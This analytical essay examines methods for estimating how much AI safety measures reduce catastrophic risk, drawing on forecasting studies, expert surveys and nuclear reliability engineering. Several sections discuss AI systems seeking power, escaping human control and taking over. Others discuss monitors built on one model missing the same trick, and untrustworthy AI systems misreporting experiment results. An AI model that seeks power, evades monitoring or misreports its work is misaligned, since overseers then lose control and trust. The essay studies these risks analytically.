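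Averaging works because one expert's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate, leaving whatever the experts have in common. A large group will nearly always reach the right answer if its members share a correct hunch, but Otis acknowledges that a larger group will be wrong more often if they share a mistake. Averaging also can't remove optimism that everyone shares, so a crowd may rank policies well and still exaggerate what all of them achieve.

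The 161 comparisons provide less evidence than 161 independent ones would, because they come from seven trials and the same policy often appears in several pairs. In one of the trials, on ways to encourage mask-wearing, individual experts were right only about half the time. The broader review by Evans and colleagues, which covers 104 papers and more than 3,000 outcomes, found that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing at choosing the better policy, which is a much more modest claim than the 86% figure.

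Nearly all of these trials tested messages, payments or training. Duckworth and Milkman note that researchers can randomly assign people to different messages far more easily than to different laws. An AI safety rule would apply to whole companies or countries, and some of its targets would try to evade it. Nobody has scored forecasts of many such rules against randomised results, so crowds' success in choosing between text messages only weakly supports trusting them to choose between regulations.

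### Whose predictions to use

Analysts who need to estimate an intervention's efficacy usually ask specialists in the subject. Training in research seems to improve predictions. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, 2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 members of the German public to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that academics predicted slightly better than other people.

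Across the platform's projects, specialists in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters. In the experiment on motivation, none of academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar settings predicted accuracy. The experts there were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but no better at ranking the 15 treatments. The virologists' poor predictions in the laboratory trial fit this pattern, although there were only 17 of them.

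People on the platform who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. An analyst who gives more weight to the expert who sounds most certain may therefore make her estimate worse.

Past accuracy is more useful for choosing forecasters. Those who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" of research results. This method requires questions that have already been answered. For AI safety measures, the closest available source would be trials like Active Site's and tests of individual safeguards.

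### Worlds that can run twice

A computer simulation can show what happens both with and without an intervention, whereas outside a trial only one of these ever happens. A researcher saves the simulated world, changes one thing in a copy and runs both versions.

IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the forecasting tournament, later ran a programme called FOCUS, which used simulations to study counterfactual forecasts. These are judgments of what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Investigators make one whenever they decide that a safeguard would have prevented an accident. IARPA's description of the programme's aims, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that organisations base their lessons for the future on these judgments, although there had been little research on their accuracy.

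An IARPA programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations so that it could compare methods of prediction. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Tetlock, his colleague Barbara Mellers and some of the superforecasters entered as a team. IARPA credits the programme with making analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary includes no scores, so it does not show how accurate the best methods were or whether any would help with catastrophes.

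A newer project, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), includes interventional forecasts in an ordinary forecasting test. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues without her, and she gets a score at once instead of waiting for years.

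To test predictions of an intervention, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change and continue playing from the copy. They have tried two changes so far, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. Nine AI models each forecast the outcome before and after learning of the change, and the researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the changed game. On average, every model's second forecast was closer, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

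Those gains are small, and a forecast can improve on one that ignored the change and still be poor. In a separate check, the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 in the ordinary game. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing left the score almost the same, at 0.165. With the switch to a republic, it rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the intervention and not just to the wording. The figures also suggest that it could not predict well what the new government would do.

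The game is hard to predict even without an intervention. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so the weakest model did worse than if it had always answered 50%. Sudden losses were particularly hard to predict. In a related analysis, a model estimated the amounts of gold that a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below, but for the most distant turns, the civilisation fell below them about half the time.

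Lee and colleagues also tested ten people, who answered 24 questions about cities, technology and gold in two worlds of the game. The participants' average error score, where lower is better, was 0.171, or 0.154 when the researchers combined their forecasts. Spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers would have scored 0.152. The participants were from the general public and the task was unfamiliar and demanding, so the result is weak evidence about experts. The questions were about the ordinary game, not an intervention, so it is still unknown how well people predict an intervention's effects in it.

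Luck complicates the comparison of two branches. A civilisation that becomes a republic may, just by chance, lose a war that it won in the original game. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same starting position many times with different random events. If a civilisation collapsed in 30 of 100 games with its original government and in 20 of 100 as a republic, the best estimate would be that becoming a republic reduces the risk of collapse by ten percentage points. Researchers could score forecasts directly against that estimate.

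Freeciv differs from the world that safety rules apply to in ways that more replays would not fix. The game's rules never change, and its computer opponents follow fixed programs. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

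## How has the method been used to estimate AI safety measures?

Outside a simulation, anyone who wants to quantify a safety rule's effect has to imagine the world with and without it. Several people have done this for AI, and others have built models of AI risk that imply how much a measure would achieve. Few followed the full procedure. Some asked for the total risk in a given future instead of adding up pathways, and some estimated risk without considering any particular measure.

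### Two safeguards against epidemics

The most specific estimate comes from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change in thirteen scenarios about what language models could do, and what difference certain safeguards would make.

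| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is for AI companies to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Together they lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. These figures assume that AI has given half of non-experts this ability. Without that assumption, the median estimate of the risk is 0.3%, so the safeguards can lower it by at most 0.3 points.

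The experts judged the total risk in each situation, so they avoided the inflation that comes from adding up many small probabilities. But they had to imagine an ability that no model had shown, and how safeguards would work if models had it.

The survey's median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that they already had. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025.

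The mistake about timing also affects the risk estimate. The 0.3% should be an average over futures in which models pass the virology test early and futures in which they do not, weighted by their probability. If the risk is 1.5% when models pass early, the probability of their passing early can have been at most 20%. Once the models passed, an expert who stood by both answers should have raised her estimate to about 1.5%.

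The forecasters who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar question. They were different people, so the gap doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. But it suggests that experts may exaggerate how much a new ability would change the risk while they still have to imagine it.

The estimate for the safeguards is nearly impossible to check. Even if AI gives half of non-experts this ability and both safeguards are in place, a year without an epidemic is less than 1% more likely if the risk is 0.4% than if it is 1.25%.

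### Four futures and two rules

In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on two areas of uncertainty, as scenario planners do. One was how fast AI would improve and whether a single system would end up far ahead. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate. The participants identified developments that could lead to each scenario, then forecast how policies would affect them.

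One worry was an AI agent that repeatedly improves its own software. The participants estimated a 90% chance of this if the American government did nothing, 67% if a rule stopped models from sending requests to themselves, and 60% if the government also banned the open release of powerful models. The last two estimates are relative reductions of 26% and 33% from the first.

These are conditional forecasts, so the 67% is an average over all futures with the first rule, including those that also have the second. The participants gave the first rule a 7% chance of existing by 2027 and both rules together a 5% chance, so about five in seven futures with the first rule also have the second. For the average to be 67%, the figure for futures with only the first rule would have to be about 85%. Taken literally, these answers imply that the first rule alone lowers the chance of self-improvement by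 only about five points, and that most of the reduction comes when both rules are in force. The participants probably did not mean this. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and possibly nobody compared their answers.

Neither rule was law in the United States in December 2026, so there is no outcome to score the 67% or the 60% against.

The workshop participants also considered a side effect of limiting computing power. They thought it would raise the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the top companies could not pull as far ahead. More rivals could make the race more dangerous, although the group that discussed this expected the benefit of slower progress to be larger. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which restricting access to powerful models reduces some risks but can increase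 the risk that a few people gain too much power. Representing either side effect would require a negative efficacy, which the simple formula does not allow.

Two of the four scenarios end in disaster, one with the human population falling sharply by 2030 and the other with humanity extinct. A reader who saw only the scenarios and gave them equal weight would put the chance of disaster at 50%, but the participants' median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030.

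In the detailed story for another scenario, where the world agrees to stop building more powerful AI, OpenAI is developing GPT-5 in mid-2025. The company did release GPT-5 that August. But in the same story China is at least five years behind and has no model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of about that standard in December 2024, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones. Anyone could download DeepSeek's model, so it also counted as an open-source equivalent of GPT-4, which the workshop's participants had given a 45% chance of appearing by 2027.

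The story was an illustration, so its mistake about China does not show that the forecasts were bad. But the plot depends on China's weakness, because China first resists a treaty limiting AI training, then signs in return for access to computing chips. A country only months behind has less reason to accept that bargain. An analyst who relied on the story would probably have been too optimistic about how well such a treaty would work.

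### What writing the story out can reveal

Readers can spot the mistake about China only because someone wrote the assumption down. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues for concrete scenarios mainly on these grounds. The group challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interest.

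The group found a gap in its own plan while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best programmers. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither country could verify that the other was complying, and that much of the technology needed for this did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it to the story, and changed their real policy priorities as well. An analyst who had just given the agreement an efficacy of 60% might never have noticed that it depended on missing technology.

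The group also gives the example of a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, an American company has to decide whether to keep using a powerful system it may not be able to trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Stopping would give the rival the lead, and continuing could mean losing control of the system. The group cannot see how the law would help at that point. A supporter could reply that the law is meant to prevent misuse by customers, or that it is only one part of a larger set of policies. The group accepts both replies. In terms of the formula, the two sides then disagree about how much of the risk comes from each pathway.

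A story in which a policy works shows only that the policy could work. The AI Futures Project compares such a story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should insist on seeing but is not enough to win the contract. The group also admits that writing a scenario can make people too confident, and cites the simulation heuristic as a reason they may overestimate how likely their own story is. It recommends writing several scenarios and asking outsiders to review them.

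The simulation heuristic is also a problem for the group's test, which treats failure to write a successful story as a big warning sign about the policy. Writers may struggle to describe a good policy in a story and may find an exciting plot in a bad one. The test is useful for finding faults that the writers can fix, but much less useful for estimating the policy's efficacy.

### Five levels of political will

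*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk that AI systems take control from humans in each of several futures, which differ in how hard people try to make AI safe. The estimates are one AI safety researcher's own judgment.

In plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety while AI advances slowly. In plan B, the American government secures one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies on a company using its lead of two to nine months over its rivals. In plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in plan E almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E.

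The difference is 68 percentage points, a relative risk reduction of 91%. But the plans also differ in political will, so the 68 points mix the effect of the plan with the effect of being in a world that would adopt it, as conditional forecasts do. If governments agreed to a ten-year slowdown because they had seen frightening evidence that AI is hard to control, the risk in that world without the plan would be higher than 75%.

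Greenblatt recommends working mainly on plans C and D, even though plan A is much safer. This makes sense if plan A is unlikely and hard to bring about. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from plan E to plan A, the total risk would fall by 0.68 points, by his figures. If plan D had a 40% chance of happening and some research lowered the risk under it by five points, the total risk would fall by two points. The choice between the campaign and the research depends on how likely each plan is and how much difference people can make, and both are further judgments.

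Outsiders can estimate some of the background, such as how far ahead the leading company is, and so whether plan C has the months it needs. They cannot observe the risks of 7% and 75%, because at most one of the five futures will happen.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. The science might be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy us. Governments might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that stop it from destroying us. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system with dangerous goals. The philosophers treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count as destruction not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

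The risk is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. This calculation is repeated for several imaginary people.

| Imaginary judge | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
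| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the difference between the two estimates of the chance of survival. The optimist puts that chance at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34.4%, so the optimist's estimate is only about three times as high.

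Nobody surveyed experts for these figures. The philosophers argue that every layer faces serious difficulties, so the strong optimist is unreasonable and the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the first two layers a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still give the last two a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk below 5%.

That argument depends on the number of layers. A person who gives every layer a 50% chance of failing gets a 12.5% risk of destruction with three layers, 6.25% with four and 3.1% with five. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they could add "other survival stories", and leave this to the reader. Leaving out ways to survive makes the estimated risk too high, the opposite of the error caused by omitting a residual category from a list of ways to be destroyed. If unlisted ways to survive would save humanity one time in five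 when the four listed layers fail, every figure in the last column is too high by a quarter.

Readers can use the table to estimate the effect of a safety measure. Suppose better monitoring raises the chance that detection works by ten percentage points. The moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5%, a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 1.25 points. The pessimist's risk falls from 65.6% to 58.3%, a relative reduction of only 11% but an absolute reduction of 7.3 points. The relative reduction depends on how likely the detection layer was to fail before the improvement. People who disagree about the total risk therefore cannot agree on the relative reduction here, although they could in the worked example of the security rule.

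A measure can also strengthen one layer while weakening another. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident could persuade the world to ban dangerous research, and that people relying on a ban should therefore prepare to make use of accidents. Work that prevents accidents would make such a ban less likely. If a measure raises the moderate optimist's chance for detection from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the risk falls only from 6.25% to 6%.

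The philosophers have in mind a period of a few thousand years, so nobody alive will be able to check the totals.

### A chain of six premises

The best-known estimate of this type is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, later asked superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and revised their answers. The table shows their medians from May 2023, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

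| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
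| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

When the superforecasters gave a probability for the whole chain, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Using medians may explain part of the gap. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But if each person multiplies their own answers, the results are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Good Judgment suspected that the method itself could also lower the result, and asked the superforecasters whether the product of their own answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

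Their answers to a related question give a third estimate. They put a 40% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, arriving by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplied together, these give 2.4%. The later date explains some of the difference from 1%, but their answers on timing are also hard to reconcile, because they gave 80% to the very capable systems in the first premise and only 40% to AGI. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ and that both answers could be right, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

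The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, with a combined probability of 42% compared with his 21%. They thought the last three much less likely, at 0.5% compared with his 25%. The main disagreement is therefore about whether people would contain the damage once AI systems started seeking power, and whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last question as largely one of ethics, on which forecasting skill is little help.

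Carlsmith had limited confidence in his 5% estimate. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

We can check the early premises long before 2070. AI systems now carry out long software projects and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so 65% for the first premise looks too low. Raising it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would increase the product of Carlsmith's probabilities from 5% to about 8%. He and the superforecasters differ most on the fifth premise, which nobody can check in time to use the answer.

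### Chains that lower the estimate and lists that raise it

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive because all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe to occur. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who expects catastrophe, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that a conjunctive model, in which several conditions must all hold, makes the risk look small whatever the evidence. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If they give each of n conditions about 50%, the outcome's probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ if all of them must hold and about (2ⁿ − 1) in 2ⁿ if any one is enough.

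To illustrate a conjunctive argument for survival, Soares suggested that humanity might need three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He did not present these numbers as his own estimates. The table shows the result of answering 50% to everything, as someone with no opinion might.

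| Model | When catastrophe occurs | Risk if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | All six premises are true | 1.6% |
| Carlsmith's shorter chain | All three premises are true | 12.5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | All four layers fail | 6.25% |
| Soares's conditions for survival | Any of the three is missing | 87.5% |

Soares found a smaller effect in his own answers. Multiplying his probabilities for the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter chain gave a 77% chance of catastrophe, and multiplying those for the six premises of the longer one gave 69%. He believed the true figure was higher than either. Carlsmith got about 5% from both chains, but he had already grown used to his answers to the longer one and did not think the exercise removed much bias.

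Carlsmith replied that some events really do need many things to go wrong, such as someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Judging that event in one step would hide how unlikely it is. He also objected that the argument for survival depends, for its answer of 87.5%, on ruling out cases where humanity might get through, such as with only ten years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community and an easy problem.

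Both objections are sound, so neither form should be the default. A chain is accurate if all its conditions are necessary and people give very high probabilities to conditions that would almost certainly follow from the earlier ones. A disjunctive list is accurate if each item is enough by itself and the person judging it does not overrate small probabilities. The experiments on unpacking and Tetlock's exercise on the future of Canada suggest that such overrating is hard to avoid.

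The wording can also hide how many chances there are for something to go wrong. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Eli Lifland, argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one AI system or group of systems taking over, but lasting safety requires that no developer releases a dangerous one. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Lifland's answers to the six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk from AI of any kind at 35% to 40%, so by his estimates the six premises leave out between a seventh and a quarter of the risk.

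Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible futures end badly and that avoiding them requires following a narrow path. A list of ways to fail can illustrate this view but cannot support it, because someone who thought nearly all futures were safe could make an equally long list of ways to succeed.

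People also compare safety plans by counting the conditions each one needs to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. Its example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four possible futures and think the best strategy is to build the ability to halt AI development. In the post's interpretation of their report, that strategy depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. Counting is a reasonable start, but some conditions may be harder to meet than others. A plan with five independent conditions that are each 90% likely has a 59% chance of success, which is higher than the 36% chance for a plan with two that are each 60% likely. The count also depends on how finely the writer divides each plan into conditions.

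The choice of model affects the estimated benefit of a measure as well as the estimated risk. Suppose every condition has a 50% chance and a measure lowers one of them to 25%. Carlsmith's model requires all six conditions, so the measure halves the risk, from 1.6% to 0.8%. In a model with three independent conditions, any of which is enough on its own, the risk falls from 87.5% to 81.25%. This is a relative reduction of 7%, but the absolute reduction, 6.25 percentage points, is about eight times as large as in Carlsmith's model.

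## How do the errors combine in the final estimate?

In the worked example of the security rule, the analyst listed four pathways with a total probability of 10% and estimated that the rule would remove 4.9 percentage points, or 49% of the total. Some of her inputs are probably wrong, so the table changes one thing at a time to show which mistakes matter most.

| Change to the example | Total risk | Points removed | Relative risk reduction |
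|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.9 | 49% |
| Every probability doubles | 20% | 9.8 | 49% |
| Unlisted pathways add 10 points, with an efficacy of 10% | 20% | 5.9 | 29.5% |
| The analyst splits theft into three parts and gives each 2% | 12% | 6.5 | 54% |
| Every efficacy halves | 10% | 2.45 | 24.5% |
| Half of the blocked probability moves to other pathways | 10% | 2.45 | 24.5% |

Doubling every probability doesn't change the 49% reduction, but it doubles the number of percentage points removed. When unlisted pathways are included, the rule removes one percentage point more than the analyst thought but a much smaller share of the risk, and the remaining risk is 14.1% instead of 5.1%. An omission of this size is quite possible, since the average list of majors in the Oklahoma experiments missed even more of the probability.

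Splitting a pathway can raise or lower the estimated relative reduction. Doctors and search planners gave the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole event, and if the analyst does the same with theft, her estimate rises to 54%. If she instead splits the state's secret project into three parts and gives each 1%, the total across all pathways is again 12%, but her estimate falls to 41% because the rule does nothing about that project.

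Halving every efficacy halves both figures. That would be a modest correction by the standard of the gym study, where forecasters were about nine times too optimistic, but a large one by the standard of the flu study, where the public's average forecast was about right.

### Why some errors cancel

Some errors cancel because the relative risk reduction is a weighted average of the efficacies. Suppose the analyst has the efficacies right but multiplies each pathway's true probability, pᵢ, by an error factor, mᵢ. A factor of 2 means that she doubled the probability, and a factor of 0 means that she left the pathway off her list. Her estimate is then:

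(m₁p₁e₁ + … + mₙpₙeₙ) ÷ (m₁p₁ + … + mₙpₙ)

If all the factors are equal, they cancel. If they differ, some algebra gives the size of her mistake:

Estimated reduction − true reduction = Cov(m, e) ÷ average m

The average and the covariance, Cov, both weight each pathway by its true share of the risk. The covariance is positive if she tends to overrate the pathways that the measure blocks well, and negative if she tends to overrate the others. When the table includes the unlisted pathways, the factor is 1 for everything on her list and 0 for everything else. Dividing the covariance of 0.0975 by the average factor of 0.5 gives 0.195, so her estimate of 49% is 19.5 percentage points above the true value of 29.5%.

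An error in a pathway's probability therefore barely changes the ratio if the efficacy on that pathway is close to the average. The rule blocks 50% of misuse by customers, close to the average, so doubling the probability of that pathway only moves the relative reduction from 49% to 49.2%. Doubling the probability of theft instead moves it to 58%.

With only four pathways, even unrelated errors may not cancel, and an error shared by all the efficacies does not cancel at all. If each probability could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true relative reduction could range from 29% to 66%, and the points removed could range from 2.45 to 9.8. The relative reduction varies proportionally less, but an official could reasonably make different decisions at 29% and 66%.

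The analyst's errors may also be related to efficacy, because the person who estimates a measure's effect is often the person who proposed it. She probably proposed it because she had been thinking about the pathways it blocks. Ideas tend to come in clusters, so her list is likely to contain more pathways of that kind. She can also picture these pathways more vividly and divide them into more parts, and both tend to raise the probabilities she assigns. These errors all inflate the share of the risk that the measure appears to remove.

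Some of the correlation may be justified. Governments write rules against theft because theft is a serious danger, so the pathways these rules block may account for a large share of the risk. A critic of a rule could also make the opposite mistake, by thinking of many ways around it and few of the attacks it would stop. The experiments on lists did not ask people to evaluate a safety measure, so they don't show how large the bias is in practice.

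### How engineers measure the same quantity

Nuclear engineers have their own names for these figures. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined "risk reduction worth" to help engineers choose the improvements that would lower a reactor's risk most. Mohindra (2002), in *Probabilistic Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the formulas. Write F for the present risk and F₀ for the risk if one particular failure could never happen:

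Risk reduction worth: F ÷ F₀

Risk reduction difference: F − F₀

Fussell-Vesely importance: (F − F₀) ÷ F

If theft became impossible in the worked example, the risk would fall by 4 percentage points, from 10% to 6%. Theft therefore has a risk reduction worth of 1.67 (10% divided by 6%) and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 40%, which is the relative risk reduction from a perfect measure against theft. For an imperfect measure, the analyst can multiply each pathway's importance by the measure's efficacy and add up the results, which gives a relative risk reduction of 49% for the security rule.

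Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define Fussell-Vesely importance slightly differently, as the probability that at least one combination of failures involving the event has occurred, given that the accident has happened. When risks are small, the two definitions give nearly the same answer. When risks are large, several pathways may occur together, so blocking one may not prevent the catastrophe.

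Suppose the four pathways are independent and have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 70%, and the theft pathway occurs in 57% of catastrophes. But making theft impossible lowers the risk only to about 50%, a relative reduction of 29%, because another pathway would still have led to catastrophe in many of those cases. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and could happen in several independent ways should therefore expect less from a measure against any one of them.

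The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), a panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that these figures are distorted when a risk assessment is incomplete, for example in how it treats fires or human performance. The committee also noted that a group of components can be important even when no single one is. Looking at components one by one is especially misleading when they are meant to back each other up. Where possible, the committee recommended directly calculating a decision's effect on the frequency of core damage.

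### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 4% of the time. If the same cause always defeats both, both fail 20% of the time, so the second adds no protection.

In the worked example, the rule reduces the 4% risk from theft to 0.8%. A second safeguard that also fails 20% of the time would reduce it further, to 0.16%, if it failed independently of the rule. If it failed whenever the rule did, the risk would stay at 0.8%.

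This is common-cause failure, also called common-mode failure, as in the Browns Ferry fire. Even a rare shared cause can account for nearly all the risk. Ten components that each have an independent 1% chance of failing will all fail together about once in 100 billion billion trials. But if just 1% of each component's failures come from something that disables all ten, they will all fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

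Mohindra's advice is to list a shared cause as a separate event with its own probability. Nuclear analysts can estimate that probability from records, using a method that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. They take a group of m similar components, such as pumps, and count how many failure events disabled one of them, two of them and so on. The "alpha factor" is the share of events that disabled exactly k components:

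αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

If 97 out of 100 events disabled one pump in a pair and three disabled both, α₂ is 3%. The figure depends on the cause. For one type of pump failure, the estimate of α₂ is 1.1% across all causes but 3.5% for environmental causes, which include fire, debris and extreme temperatures.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. As failures become rarer, Ma and colleagues expect the lack of data to make the estimates increasingly difficult.

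Analysts of AI risk have no comparable records, and Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify the risk tend to overlook how one event's probability depends on another's. Shared causes can create this dependence. For example, two monitoring systems built on the same AI model may miss the same trick, and a company racing a rival may switch both off.

In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant guessed that a large amount of ordinary machine learning research, done very well at the critical time, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that a 90% reduction could not be right, because the research ideas would tend to work or fail together. The plan also had possibly untrustworthy AI systems run experiments under human control, and mistakes in controlling them would add to the risk.

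To illustrate the first part of this objection, suppose four ideas each have an independent 50% chance of preventing a takeover. Together they would prevent 94% of takeovers. But if all four work only when researchers can trust the results their AI systems report, and there is a 60% chance that they can, then the four ideas can't prevent more than 60% of takeovers. Adding a fifth idea with the same weakness would not raise that limit.

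### Attackers who try something else

The formula assumes that a blocked attacker gives up, but terrorists have not always done so. After airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, skyjackings fell steeply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than skyjackings in the 1970s. A measure can therefore reduce the attacks it targets and still increase the total harm.

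Terrorists also found ways past the detectors. Skyjackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns or threatened to ignite bottles of liquid. An analyst who had correctly estimated the detectors' efficacy in 1973 would have needed to lower her estimate a few years later.

The effects on other kinds of attack were mixed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used data from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors increased kidnappings and assassinations but reduced incidents involving diplomats. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. These findings come from changes over time, not randomised experiments, so other events may partly explain them. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) also used time series to study three counterterrorism measures, and found that they worked, in most cases without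 pushing terrorists towards other methods.

Criminologists call this kind of substitution displacement, and most of their evidence suggests that it is partial or absent. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding. Displacement was the exception, and where it occurred, it was smaller on average than the gains. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies of police work focused on small areas with a lot of crime, and finds that crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise.

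One explanation is that many offenders don't think another attempt is worth the trouble. In interviews by Bennett and Wright (1984), only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary.

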